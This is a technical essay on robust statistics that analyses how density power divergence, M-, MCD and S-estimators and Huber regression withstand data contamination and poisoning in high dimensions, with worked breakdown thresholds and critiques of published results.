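No other M-estimator would do much better by this measure. If all clean data shift slightly, the estimate must shift by the same amount, which implies E[IF(X)·X] = p, where the dot is the inner product. That average cannot exceed γ·E|X|, so γ is at least p/E|X|. For p = 100 this lower bound is 10.03, and the DPD estimator at α = 1/101 comes within 1% of it. So in high dimensions, no choice of score makes the worst first-order effect of a small share ε of poison much smaller than ε√p.

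### Poison with the same distances as clean data

Five per cent of the data at a single point would be easy to notice, but the earlier attack that makes every negative coordinate of a clean draw positive is harder to notice. We again take p = 100 and ε = 10%.

By symmetry, this poison shifts every coordinate of the DPD estimate by the same amount b. Working out the normal integrals on both sides of the estimating equation gives

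(1−ε)b = ε · (2Φ(t))^(p−1) · [2√(1+α)·φ(t) − 2bΦ(t)], with t = αb/√(1+α)

The total error is b√p. Solving the equation numerically gives:

| α | Relative efficiency | Largest influence of one point | Total error from 10% all-positive poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 100% | unlimited | 0.80 |
| 0.0099 | 99.5% | 10.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 98.1% | 11.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 89.1% | 33 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 65.5% | 248 | 7.6 |

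Every positive α in the table does worse than the mean, and at α = 0.1 the estimate moves almost all the way to the centre of the poison. This happens because all-positive points are packed more tightly than clean ones, with each coordinate having a variance of 0.36 around its own average instead of 1. The difference compounds over 100 coordinates, so with bumps 3.2 wide, the poisoned tenth of the data produces a higher peak than the clean nine tenths. With bumps 10 wide, the two groups blur together and the estimate behaves like a mean. In 100 dimensions, raising α can therefore reduce both efficiency and robustness, although it is often described as trading the first for the second.

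### How practitioners choose α

Some users simply fix a value. *Generalized Wald-type Tests based on Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimators*, a 2014 paper on hypothesis testing, considers 0.6 a suitable conservative choice, but prefers a rule that Warwick and Jones introduced in 2005. Their rule needs a pilot estimate θ_P, usually the DPD estimate at α = 0.5, and picks the α that minimises an estimated mean squared error:

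|θ̂_α − θ_P|² + (1/n) · trace of the estimated V_α

The first term approximates the squared bias, assuming the pilot is roughly right, and the second is the variance. When contamination pulls the low-α estimates away from the pilot, the rule selects a larger α. In the simulations of *Power divergence approach for one-shot device testing under competing risks* (2020), which concern devices destroyed by testing, the selected α rose with the level of contamination, and a moderate α worked best for the pilot.

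The method's weakness is its dependence on the pilot estimate. *Robust inference for intermittently-monitored step-stress tests under Weibull lifetime distributions* (2022) describes an earlier study in which the selected estimates were very close to whichever pilot the analyst had chosen. To reduce this dependence, Basak, Basu and Jones proposed in 2021 using the selected estimate as the next pilot and repeating until the choice stops changing. They found that in many models all robust pilots from the DPD family then lead to the same α. *The extended Bregman divergence and parametric estimation* (2021) adds that the starting point must itself be a good robust estimate. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) applies the iterated rule to a model with two failure rates, starting from 0.5 and choosing among 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

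Other researchers avoid the pilot by using score matching, which evaluates a fitted density by the slope of its logarithm. *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence* (2021) compares such a criterion with the iterated rule. On one data set the two methods gave tuning parameters of 0.09 and 0.23, but the fitted normal curves were almost the same. *Inequality Constrained Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimation in Panel Count Data* (2025) also selects its tuning parameter by score matching. Computing time can be another reason to switch. *Exponential-polynomial divergence based inference for nondestructive one-shot devices under progressive stress model* (2025) found that the iterated rule became extremely slow with three tuning parameters.

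A poisoner can exploit the Warwick–Jones rule because it detects contamination only through disagreement between estimates. Suppose 90 observations follow a standard normal distribution and 10 poisoned ones lie at 1.6. Ignoring sampling noise, the mean is too high by 0.16 and the pilot at α = 0.5 by 0.18. The squared difference is only 0.0003. With the variance taken from the model, the estimated mean squared error is 0.0103 at α = 0 and 0.0105 at α = 0.2, and it keeps rising with α. On the six-value grid the rule therefore selects the plain mean. The estimated error there is about 0.010, although the squared bias alone is 0.026. Iterating does not change the selection, because once the mean is the pilot, the squared difference is zero at α = 0 and no other α has a smaller variance.

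A different problem in high dimensions is that the usual pilot is useless. With p = 100 and α = 0.5, the objective it maximizes has its highest peak at a single data point in any sample of realistic size, so the distance between θ̂_α and θ_P mostly measures the pilot's error. With many parameters, the pilot would need an α of order 1/p, which is far smaller than any of these conventional pilots uses.

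### The best variance for a required breakdown point

This selection process does not show that the DPD is the right family to select from. *Robust Inference Using the Exponential-Polynomial Divergence* (2020) embedded the DPD in a larger family and found that the best data-driven choice usually lay outside the DPD. In 2026, Roy, Basu and colleagues tried to settle which divergence to use by looking for the one with the smallest variance among those that guarantee a required breakdown point ε*.

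They searched the generalised alpha-beta family, which has two parameters α and β and an increasing function h:

d(f, g) = h(∫f^(α+β))/(β(α+β)) + h(∫g^(α+β))/(α(α+β)) − h(∫f^α g^β)/(αβ)

The function h(eˣ) must also be convex. With β = 1 and h(x) = x, this is the DPD divided by 1 + α. With β = 1 and h(x) = log x, it is another popular choice, the logarithmic DPD. Their theorem states that for α, β > 0 the best h is a power function:

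h(x) = (x^κ − 1)/κ, with κ = −log(1 + β/α) / (β·log(1 − ε*))

For β = 0 the exponent is κ = −1/(α·log(1 − ε*)). The exponent depends only on α, β and ε*, not on the model or the form of the contamination. (The paper writes φ* for κ, and the informal statement in its introduction omits the minus sign when β > 0.)

The argument sets a limit on growth against a reward for curvature. To guarantee the breakdown point, Roy and colleagues require that

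h((1 − ε*)^β x) ≥ (α/(α+β)) · h(x) for every x > 0

which stops h from growing too fast. In their variance formula, h matters only through x·h″(x)/h′(x), and a larger value means a smaller variance. No h is best for every clean density, so they maximise the smallest value of this ratio over all x. For a power function the ratio is κ − 1 everywhere, and κ can rise until (1 − ε*)^(βκ) = α/(α+β), which gives the formula.

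With β = 1 and a required breakdown point of 1/2, κ is 1 at α = 1, 1.58 at α = 0.5 and 3.46 at α = 0.1. The DPD has κ = 1, so it is optimal only when α = (1 − ε*)/ε*, which is 1 for a breakdown point of 1/2 and 3 for a breakdown point of 1/4. Within the usual range of α up to 1, the DPD is therefore optimal under the theorem only at α = 1.

For a normal mean with known covariance and β = 1, every h in the family gives the same estimate, because h is increasing and the integral ∫f^(1+α) does not depend on the mean. All the efficiencies and influences above therefore apply to the whole family, and the choice of h matters only for parameters such as a scale.

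The theorem also requires a smooth, identifiable model that the clean data follow. With β = 1 the sample average can be used directly, but other values of β require discrete data or a smoothed density estimate. The contamination must eventually stop overlapping with the clean density and with any model density away from the edge of the parameter space, so the guarantee does not cover poison in the bulk of the data.

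There is also a restriction on how concentrated the poison may be. The full breakdown constraint contains a term for this, which Roy and colleagues try to remove by adding a constant to h, but the constant cancels out of the constraint. Direct calculation shows that the optimal power function violates the full constraint whenever the term is positive. However, another result in the same paper gives this function a breakdown point of at least ε*, provided that the poison is no more concentrated than the fitted density as the estimate approaches the edge. Tight clusters do not meet this condition. For a normal mean with p = 100 and α = 0.1, identical points making up 0.9% of the data are enough to produce a higher peak than the clean observations.

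The variance formula has a more serious problem. In the estimating equation, h′ multiplies the data term and is itself evaluated at a sample average. Roy and colleagues treat that factor as fixed in the variance, although their influence function correctly lets it vary. For a single parameter and β = 1, write M = ∫f^(1+α), P = ∫f^(1+α)u and Q = ∫f^(1+α)u². The influence function is then

IF(x) = [f(x)^α u(x) − P + (κ−1)(P/M)(f(x)^α − M)] / [Q + (κ−1)P²/M]

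and the variance formula leaves out the term with f(x)^α − M. The omission is harmless when P = 0, as it is for a normal mean, but it matters in the paper's own test case, the scale of a gamma distribution with known shape 2 and true scale 1. The Fisher information there is 2, so no regular estimator can have a variance below 0.5/n in large samples. Yet the paper's table lists variances as low as 0.047/n.

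Averaging IF² gives a variance of 0.80/n for the DPD at α = 1. For the optimal alternative with κ = 1.61, it gives 0.75/n, while the paper reports 0.605/n. For κ = 13.5, the corrected variance is 0.69/n instead of 0.047/n. The variance is lowest near κ = 6.6, at 0.67/n, and then rises. A larger κ can therefore still improve on the DPD, but the proof relies on the variance always falling as κ grows, and in this example it does not. Until someone repairs that step, the formula is only a candidate for the best divergence.

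Even if the theorem were repaired, the user would still have to choose α. Roy and colleagues note that a small α makes κ large and the estimate numerically unstable. They suggest alternating between estimating the parameters and picking the α that gives the smallest variance, but they have not shown that this procedure converges.

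## Breakdown of location and scatter estimates in many dimensions

The calculations for the DPD estimator assumed a known covariance. Usually an analyst has to estimate it together with the centre. Robust methods then measure how far an observation x lies from the centre t by its Mahalanobis distance, the square root of

s = (x − t)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − t)

where V is the estimated scatter matrix. This distance counts standard deviations along whichever direction x lies. If poison distorts V, distant points can look close, and the estimate of the centre then fails too.

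A scatter estimate breaks down if its variance in some direction grows without limit (explosion) or shrinks to zero (implosion). *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) points out that implosion matters because many methods need the inverse of the estimated scatter matrix, and a singular matrix has no inverse.

A classical family of M-estimators has a breakdown point of at most 1/(p+1) in p dimensions, which is below 1% when p = 100. The DPD estimator has a breakdown point of at least α/(1+α) in every dimension, which is 9.1% at α = 0.1. However, the DPD bound does not cover the kinds of contamination that do the most damage in high dimensions, so the two bounds are not directly comparable.

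### Why M-estimators of scatter break down at 1/(p+1)

Estimates of the centre t and scatter V are affine equivariant if replacing each observation x with Ax + b, for any invertible matrix A and vector b, changes t to At + b and V to AVAᵀ. Conclusions then do not depend on the units or on whether two variables are replaced by their sum and difference. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of 1/2 in every dimension, but it is not affine equivariant because rotating the axes can change the estimate.

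Ricardo Maronna proposed affine-equivariant M-estimators in 1976. For a given centre t, the scatter estimate V solves

V = average of u(sᵢ)(xᵢ − t)(xᵢ − t)ᵀ

The scatter estimate V is a covariance matrix with weights u(sᵢ) that depend on distances measured under V itself. The weight u(s) never rises with distance, while the product ψ(s) = s·u(s) never falls and has a finite upper limit K. Multiplying both sides of the equation that defines V by V⁻¹ and taking the trace shows that the average of ψ(sᵢ) must equal p. In coordinates where V is the identity, each of the p directions contributes exactly 1 to this average.

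Suppose an attacker puts a fraction ε of the data at a single, very distant point. If V stays bounded, each of these points has a very large distance and contributes K, all in the same direction. Together they contribute εK in that direction, where the total is 1. This is impossible when ε exceeds 1/K, so V must then grow without bound.

The attacker can also place points at the centre, where they contribute nothing. The remaining data contribute at most (1 − ε)K, which is less than p when ε exceeds 1 − p/K. The breakdown point is therefore no larger than the smaller of 1/K and 1 − p/K. This bound is largest at K = p + 1, where it equals 1/(p+1).

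Maronna derived this as an upper bound. Tyler's *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014, originally a 1986 technical report) proved that it is the exact breakdown point when the centre is known and the sample has more than p(p − 1) clean observations in general position. Tyler also attributed the low value to contamination in a line or plane through the centre. If distant points are spread over all directions, their contribution εK is divided among p directions, and V grows without bound only when ε exceeds p/K. The table applies his formulas to p = 100 in large samples.

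| Limit K | Distant points on one line | Distant points in all directions | Points at the centre | Copies of one clean point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.99% | 2% |
| 125 | 0.80% | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With K = 2p, the estimator tolerates nearly 50% contamination of every kind except distant points along a few directions. It tolerates only half as much of that kind as it does with K = p + 1, and an attacker can easily arrange such points.

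An attacker can cause the failure in the last column without using unusual values. With K = 101, the attacker can duplicate one genuine record at an ordinary distance from the centre until the copies make up 2% of the data, and V then collapses onto the line through the centre and that record.

When distant points on one line make V explode, only the variance along that line grows without bound, as Tyler shows for a single distant cluster. A defender can therefore see a suspicious direction by inspecting the fitted matrix, but will miss the poisoned points by only removing distant ones. With K = 200 and 5% of the data in the cluster, ψ is, by direct calculation, 1/0.05 = 20 for each poisoned point, while clean points average 104. If ψ rises in proportion to s until it reaches K, the poisoned points appear to lie at only 44% of the typical clean distance from the centre.

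The bound applies to estimators whose scores never fall with distance. Estimators with redescending scores, such as the DPD estimator, are outside Maronna's family, so they could in principle do better.

### The DPD bound and its assumptions

In 2025 Roy and colleagues proved that the DPD estimator has a breakdown point of at least α/(1+α), for α between 0 and 1, under these assumptions:

- The clean data follow the model exactly.
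- The contamination moves away until it no longer overlaps with any model density whose parameters stay away from the edge of the parameter space.
- Model densities near that edge no longer overlap with the clean data.
- The integrals ∫f^(1+α) and ∫k^(1+α) stay bounded, where f is any model density and k is the density of the contamination.
- The contamination is no more concentrated than the fitted density as the estimate approaches the edge, so that ∫k^(1+α) ≤ ∫f^(1+α).

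The reason for the bound appears when we compare the DPD objective at the true parameters with its value near the edge. Write M for ∫g^(1+α), where g is the clean density. At the true parameters, the contamination adds nothing and the objective is

M·[1 − (1 + 1/α)(1 − ε)]

This is negative whenever ε < 1/(1+α). Near the edge the clean data add nothing, and the objective is

∫f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α)·ε·∫f^α k

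Hölder's inequality and the concentration assumption imply that ∫f^α k is at most ∫f^(1+α). The objective near the edge is therefore at least (1 − (1 + 1/α)ε) ∫f^(1+α), which is nonnegative when ε ≤ α/(1+α). Since the objective is lower at the true parameters, the estimate stays away from the edge in any dimension.

When the covariance is known and the contamination differs from the clean data only in location, the comparison reduces to 1 − ε against ε, so the breakdown point of the centre estimate is 1/2 for every positive α.

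The theorem does not cover poison that overlaps with the model, such as the all-positive poison that moved the estimate by 7.6 in 100 dimensions at α = 0.1.

Roy and colleagues (2026) illustrate the dimension-free result with a simulation at α = 0.5. The contamination had the same covariance as the clean data and a mean exactly 100 away in every dimension. The error stayed stable up to 50% contamination and never came near 100. This is the most favourable case in the theory, where the poison is far from the clean data and has the same shape.

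The simulation has two further problems. First, the covariance matrix in the paper has ones on the diagonal, 0.9 next to it and zeros elsewhere. In three or more dimensions this matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so no data can have that covariance, and the experiment must have used a different matrix. Second, the highest peak at α = 0.5 and p = 100 sits on a single data point, so an exact minimiser would sometimes land on a poisoned point. Stable errors in such dimensions would therefore have to come from an algorithm that stops at a local solution.

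### A tight cluster in 100 dimensions

The concentration assumption is the one that a poisoner can most easily violate. For a normal mean with known covariance I, the DPD estimate is the highest peak of the summed bumps. The clean data produce a peak of height (1 − ε)(1+α)^(−p/2) at their centre. A cluster of identical points far away produces a peak of height ε, because its bumps coincide. The cluster captures the estimate once

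ε > 1 / (1 + (1+α)^(p/2))

Direct calculation gives these thresholds:

| p | 1/(p+1), for comparison | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1/(p+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 38% | 12% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.84% | practically 0 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 38% |

The general bound gives a breakdown point of 9.1% at α = 0.1 and 33% at α = 0.5. In 100 dimensions, however, a tight cluster of poisoned points breaks the estimator with less than a tenth of that contamination at α = 0.1 and a negligible fraction of it at α = 0.5. Raising α makes the estimator less robust here because it narrows the bumps, which then overlap less among the spread-out clean points but still coincide in the cluster.

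The largest influence of a single point is smallest at α = 1/(p+1). At that value the estimator withstands a cluster of up to 38% of the data, but the general bound is only 1/(p+2), slightly below Maronna's 1/(p+1). The bound is independent of the dimension only if α stays fixed as p grows, and a fixed α makes the estimator inefficient and easy to capture.

A nearby cluster can also move the estimate. With p = 100 and α = 0.1, copies of one clean record at distance 10 move the estimated centre to that record when they make up 0.84% of the data, almost the same share as for a distant cluster. Ninety copies are enough in a data set of 10,000. This is technically not breakdown, because the error is about 10 rather than unlimited, but the estimate is then as far from the true centre as a typical clean point.

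Deleting exact duplicates would stop this attack, so a cautious attacker would spread the cluster slightly. If poisoned points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ in each coordinate, against 1 for clean points, the threshold becomes

1 / (1 + [(1+α)/(1+ατ²)]^(p/2))

| Spread τ of distant poison, p = 100 | Threshold at α = 0.1 | Threshold at α = 1/101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical points) | 0.84% | 38% |
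| 0.5 | 2.8% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 48% |
| 1 (same spread as clean data) | 50% | 50% |

The 50% result at α = 0.1 therefore depends heavily on how widely the poison is spread. Poison that is only 10% narrower in each coordinate reduces the breakdown point to 30%, and when τ is below about 0.7, the breakdown point is lower than the general bound of 9.1%.

### When the scatter estimate collapses

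With an unknown covariance, a tight cluster can do even more harm. Apart from a constant factor, the DPD objective for a normal model with covariance Σ is

det(Σ)^(−α/2) · [(1+α)^(−p/2) − (1 + 1/α) · average of exp(−αsᵢ/2)]

Suppose a share ε of the data lies exactly in one hyperplane, a flat subspace of dimension p − 1. Move the centre into it, make the variances within the hyperplane very large, and let the variance at right angles shrink towards zero. The points in the hyperplane then have weights close to 1, and all others have weights close to 0. If

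ε > α / (1+α)^((p+2)/2)

the bracket is negative while the factor in front grows without limit, so the objective falls to minus infinity and has no minimum. In one dimension the formula reads α/(1+α)^(3/2). According to Jana, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator*, this is the breakdown point that Basu and colleagues found in 1998 for the centre and scale of a normal distribution together.

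The table compares this limit with Maronna's bound, counting collapse as breakdown for both.

| p | M-estimators of scatter, at best | DPD with α = 0.1 | DPD with the best α up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.7% | 35% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | practically 0 | 0.07% |

When the covariance is unknown, the DPD estimator thus tolerates less contamination than the M-estimators whose low breakdown point it was meant to improve on. It can fail even without an attacker, because any p observations lie in some hyperplane. With p = 100 and α = 0.1, the objective has no minimum in a clean sample of fewer than about 130,000 observations. An algorithm may still find a sensible local solution, but the breakdown theorem concerns the global minimum.

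Roy and colleagues rule out collapse by requiring the determinant of Σ to stay above a small positive number. The DPD estimator then has a breakdown point of 1/2 under normal contamination whose covariance determinant grows without limit. However, the lower bound gives little protection against tight clusters. With p = 100 and α = 0.1, a bound of 0.01 raises the share of the data that a distant cluster needs to cause breakdown from 0.08% to only about 0.7%.

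They also simulated estimating both centre and scale in one dimension, with the contamination clustered at 5 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The location estimate stayed accurate until nearly half of the data was contaminated. The scale estimate stayed accurate until contamination reached between 20% and 40%, depending on α, then jumped upwards, and dropped to nearly zero at around 50%. By direct calculation, the exact minimiser at α = 1 moves to the cluster when contamination reaches about 37%, so the published curves appear to follow a local minimum.

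The same questions arise in principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Roy, Basu and Ghosh (2023), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis using Density Power Divergence*, estimate these directions and their variances by minimising the objective above, or its equivalent for other elliptical distributions. They use a robust estimate of the centre and compute the components by alternating regressions, which avoids inverting large matrices. In their simulations, the method performed about as well as existing robust methods or better. They also applied it to credit card fraud.

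They report a lower bound on the breakdown point that depends on α but not on p. For normal data, however, their objective contains the product of all the variances raised to the power −α/2, so it has no minimum once too many points lie in a hyperplane through the centre. Protecting against such poison requires a lower bound on each variance, because a lower bound on their product still lets one variance shrink while others grow.

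### Estimators with a breakdown point near one half

Some affine-equivariant estimators keep a high breakdown point. The best known is Peter Rousseeuw's minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator, which *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) reviews. From n observations, MCD selects the h, at least half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and which therefore fill the smallest volume. Their mean estimates the centre, and a multiple of their covariance matrix estimates the scatter. The breakdown point is about (n − h)/n and is highest when h is (n + p + 1)/2, rounded down, where p is the number of dimensions.

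This maximum is close to 50% only if n is much larger than p. According to *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, an attacker can break any affine-equivariant scatter estimator by replacing (n − p + 1)/2 observations, rounded down. To break the MCD, the attacker places the poison in the hyperplane through p clean points. Once that hyperplane contains h points, poisoned and clean together, the smallest determinant is zero. With p = 100, the maximum is 45% for 1,000 observations, 25% for 200 and 17% for 150, and it reaches zero when n equals p.

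The MCD also fails when p ≥ h, because the covariance matrix of every h-point subset then has a determinant of zero. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) notes that this can rule it out in studies where a modest number of laboratories measure many quantities. *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (2017) proposes minimising the determinant of a regularised covariance matrix instead, which is always invertible. This estimator keeps the MCD's good breakdown properties in high dimensions, but given the limit above, it can do so for p ≥ n only by giving up affine equivariance.

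Computing the exact MCD means searching all subsets of size h, and 100 observations have about 10²⁹ subsets of size 50. The usual algorithm, FAST-MCD, starts from many small random subsets. It repeatedly fits a mean and covariance and keeps the h observations closest to the fit, which never increases the covariance determinant. Analysts have used it on data sets of around 10,000 points, according to *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data*.

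A good start is harder to find in high dimensions. When p = 100, a random subset needs at least 101 points to give a non-singular covariance matrix. A subset of that size is entirely clean about once in 42,000 draws at 10% contamination and once in six billion at 20%. Later steps can repair a partly contaminated start, but this is not guaranteed. The exact minimiser has a high breakdown point, but the solution the algorithm returns may not.

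Keeping only half of the data wastes information, so FAST-MCD adds a reweighting step that restores most clean observations. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* reports that this step keeps the breakdown point and makes the estimate much more efficient.

S-estimators, the other main family, choose the centre t and scatter matrix V that minimise the determinant of V. The constraint is that a bounded loss, averaged over the points' distances, must equal a fixed value. For a breakdown point near 50%, that value is half the maximum loss. With Tukey's biweight loss in one dimension, this requires a cut-off of 1.55 standard deviations, and the estimator gives zero weight to the 12% of clean points beyond it.

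David Rocke pointed out in 1996 that, in high dimensions, the breakdown point of this construction can approach 50% while the estimator fails to reject points far from the bulk. The distances of clean points are all close to √p, so a clean point has half the maximum loss only if the cut-off is about 2.2√p. With p = 100, the cut-off is 22, although clean points lie at a distance of about 10 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A point at 15, seven standard deviations outside the bulk, still gets nearly half the weight of a clean point. Clean points get almost equal weights, so the estimator is highly efficient but behaves much like the ordinary mean and covariance matrix for anything near the bulk.

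The MCD does worse than the mean against the all-positive poison. With p = 100, ε = 10% and a large sample with h = n/2, including all the poison in the chosen half multiplies the variance in one direction by about 12 but lowers it by about 14% in each of the other 99, because all-positive points are more tightly packed. By direct calculation, the determinant, which the MCD minimizes, falls by a factor of more than 100,000. The MCD therefore keeps every poisoned point and discards more than half of the clean ones. Poison makes up 20% of the chosen half, and the raw estimate of the centre is off by 1.6, compared with 0.80 for the mean. The MCD's breakdown point of nearly 50% is correct but irrelevant to this attack. Spectral filtering addresses the attack directly by looking for directions with excess variance.

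Roy, Basu and Ghosh similarly object that principal components from high-breakdown methods can have low efficiency and sometimes a large bias at contamination levels well below the breakdown point.

All these breakdown points count whole observations as good or bad. If errors instead affect 1% of the entries in each of 100 columns independently, only about 37% of the rows are clean, so a method that tolerates 50% bad rows can fail. When contamination affects only a few coordinates, Roy and colleagues expect the DPD estimator to tolerate a larger share of it than their bounds guarantee, but they have not proved this.

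### Observations with different distributions

The theorems so far assume that all clean observations come from one distribution. In a regression with fixed covariates, each response has its own distribution, but all of these distributions depend on the same coefficients. Jana and colleagues extend the DPD bound to this case. Their estimator minimises the average divergence over the observations. Their contamination model replaces each response distribution Gᵢ with (1 − ε)Gᵢ + εKᵢ, so the contamination can differ between observations. The earlier assumptions must hold uniformly over all observations, and the bound is again α/(1+α).

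Here the claim of independence from the dimension is much more convincing. The densities describe a single response, so the factor (1+α)^(p/2) does not arise, however many coefficients the model has. Consider linear regression with normal errors of known variance, and suppose an attacker places a share ε of the responses exactly on the predictions of a very different set of coefficients. By direct calculation, this captures the DPD estimate when

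ε > 1 / (1 + √(1+α))

provided that there are many more observations than coefficients. The threshold is 49% at α = 0.1 and 41% at α = 1. The second figure is below the 50% that the general bound gives at α = 1, because responses with no noise are more concentrated than the model allows.

Jana and colleagues hold the covariates fixed and contaminate only the responses. Their setting omits an important ability of poisoners, who can also choose the covariates when they add whole records to a training set.

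## Huber regression when parameters are nearly as many as observations

Linear regression models a response as y = x·β + e, where x holds p predictors, β holds their coefficients and e is the error. A regression M-estimator is the β that minimises Σ ρ(yᵢ − xᵢ·β), and Huber regression uses the loss ρ whose score is capped.

If p stays fixed while n grows, the theory for a single centre carries over. With independent standard normal predictors, each coefficient has a variance of about V/n, where V = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² as before. Huber looked beyond fixed p in his 1972 Wald lectures. According to Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, he also passed on a rule from crystallographers to keep more than five observations per parameter. Proportional asymptotics, the theory for smaller ratios, lets n and p grow together so that n/p tends to a constant m above 1.

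### Noise from the other coefficients

Suppose an analyst leaves out observation i and fits the coefficients to the rest. The prediction error for the missing observation is

yᵢ − xᵢ·β̂ = eᵢ − xᵢ·(β̂ − β)

The predictors xᵢ are independent of this fit, so the last term acts as extra normal noise with standard deviation r, the length of β̂ − β. As n grows, r goes to zero if p is fixed, but not if n/p stays constant.

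Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean and colleagues worked out the size of r in 2013. Their co-author Bickel (2012), in *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*, sets out the argument. Let w = e + rZ be the left-out residual, with Z standard normal. Putting the observation back pulls the fit towards it and shrinks its residual from w to R, the value that minimises ρ(R) + (w − R)²/(2b). The two unknowns b and r solve

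average slope of R as a function of w = 1 − p/n
average of (w − R)² = (p/n)·r²

For least squares, R is a constant fraction of w, and the first equation sets that fraction to 1 − p/n. The second then becomes (p/n)²(σ² + r²) = (p/n)r², where σ² is the error variance, so r² = σ²/(m − 1). At n = 2p, the other coefficients contribute as much noise as the errors. The variance factor is V = m·r² = σ²/(1 − 1/m), which at n = 2p is twice the classical value.

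The original derivation was partly heuristic, and El Karoui (2013) proved the result in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*. In practice, the result means that standard errors from ordinary robust-regression software can be far too small. *Asymptotics for high dimensional regression M-estimates* uses the example of a study with n = 50 and p = 40. The usual degrees-of-freedom adjustment largely corrects the least-squares standard errors there, but it does not correct those of M-estimators in general.

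### When least squares beats least absolute deviations

When errors follow a Laplace distribution, with density exp(−|e|)/2, least absolute deviations is the maximum likelihood estimator, and with p fixed it has half the variance of least squares. El Karoui, Bean and colleagues found that least squares has the lower variance once p/n exceeds roughly 0.3. Solving the two equations numerically gives a crossover at 0.30, or 3.3 observations per parameter.

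The reversal comes from the extra normal noise, rZ. The absolute loss is efficient for Laplace errors because their density has a sharp peak at zero, and adding rZ blurs that peak. As r grows, e + rZ becomes closer to normal, and squared loss suits normal noise.

The best loss therefore depends on m as well as on the error distribution. *Optimal M-estimation in high-dimensional regression* (Bean, Bickel and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm for computing this loss when the log density of the errors is concave. The algorithm uses the density of e + rZ in place of the density of e. Bean's slides, *High-dimensional regression* (2013), give r ≈ 1.35 for this loss under Laplace errors at n = 2p. The table shows V; the value for least absolute deviations at n = 2p comes from a direct calculation.

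| Loss, Laplace errors | V with p fixed | V with n = 2p |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Least absolute deviations | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Best convex loss | 1.0 | 3.6 |

With normal errors, least squares is the best convex loss at every ratio of p to n, but Huber regression loses slightly less efficiency relative to it as that ratio grows. By direct calculation, Huber regression with a cap of 1.345 error standard deviations is 98% as efficient as least squares at n = 2p, compared with 95% when p stays fixed as n grows. Fitting so many coefficients shrinks the residuals, so fewer of them reach the cap.

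A defender cannot just use the best loss, because computing it requires knowing the error distribution, and a contaminator chooses part of that distribution. In 2012 Bickel listed the robust version of the problem as open. In that version, the errors are known only to be close to normal.

### Variance breakdown

Donoho and Montanari solved that problem for one family of estimators. They assume that the predictors are independent and normal and that the errors follow the contamination model (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where H is arbitrary. The statistician chooses the cap in Huber's score, and an opponent chooses H to maximise V.

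Let v be the worst-case variance in Huber's original game for estimating a single centre. At ε = 10%, v is 1.49. In general, v equals 1/I, where I is the Fisher information of the least favourable contaminated density. Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about the centre.

The worst H sends its errors towards infinity, where each one exerts the full pull of the cap and extra noise makes no difference. The clean errors now have variance 1 + r² instead of 1. If the cap widens in proportion, the game is Huber's with everything rescaled:

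V = (1 + r²)·v, with r² = V/m

Solving for V gives the minimax variance:

V = v/(1 − v/m) = 1/(I − 1/m)

This holds when m·I > 1, that is, when the Fisher information per parameter exceeds 1. Otherwise the opponent can make V arbitrarily large, whatever the cap, because errors in the coefficients add noise to the residuals, which adds more error to the coefficients. Each round of this feedback multiplies the added variance by v/m, so the total added variance diverges once v reaches m.

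For ε = 10% and m = 2, I = 1/1.49 = 0.671 and V = 1/(0.671 − 0.5) = 5.84. The other entries below come from the same formula. The classical formula gives 1.49 in this case, so it understates the worst-case standard error by half.

| Contaminated share ε | p fixed | n = 10p | n = 5p | n = 2p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.28 |
| 5% | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 3.38 |
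| 10% | 1.49 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 5.84 |
| 20% | 2.05 | 2.57 | 3.46 | infinite |
| Share at which V becomes infinite | none | 61% | 46% | 19% |

The crystallographers' rule looks sensible in this light. With five observations per parameter, 10% contamination costs only moderately more than the classical theory predicts.

At Huber's minimax cap, I equals (1 − ε)(2Φ(c) − 1), the share of observations that are clean and lie inside the cap. Only these observations contribute differently to the estimating equations when the coefficients change slightly, because a capped observation's contribution stays constant. The variance becomes infinite at the threshold, where the clean observations inside the cap no longer outnumber the parameters.

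Donoho and Montanari checked the theory on simulated data with n = 500 and p = 250, placing the bad errors at ±μ. With 5% contamination, the standard error (on the scale of √V) was 1.87 at μ = 5 and 1.84 at μ = 100, in line with the predicted limit of √3.38 = 1.84. With 18.75% contamination, just below the threshold, the standard error rose from 1.99 at μ = 2 to 37.9 at μ = 100.

That last figure is more than three times the theoretical maximum of √136.4, about 11.7. A likely reason is that the number of bad errors varies from sample to sample. With 500 observations, the contaminated share has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so about two in five samples exceed the threshold. A defender with a few hundred observations should therefore stay well below the published limit.

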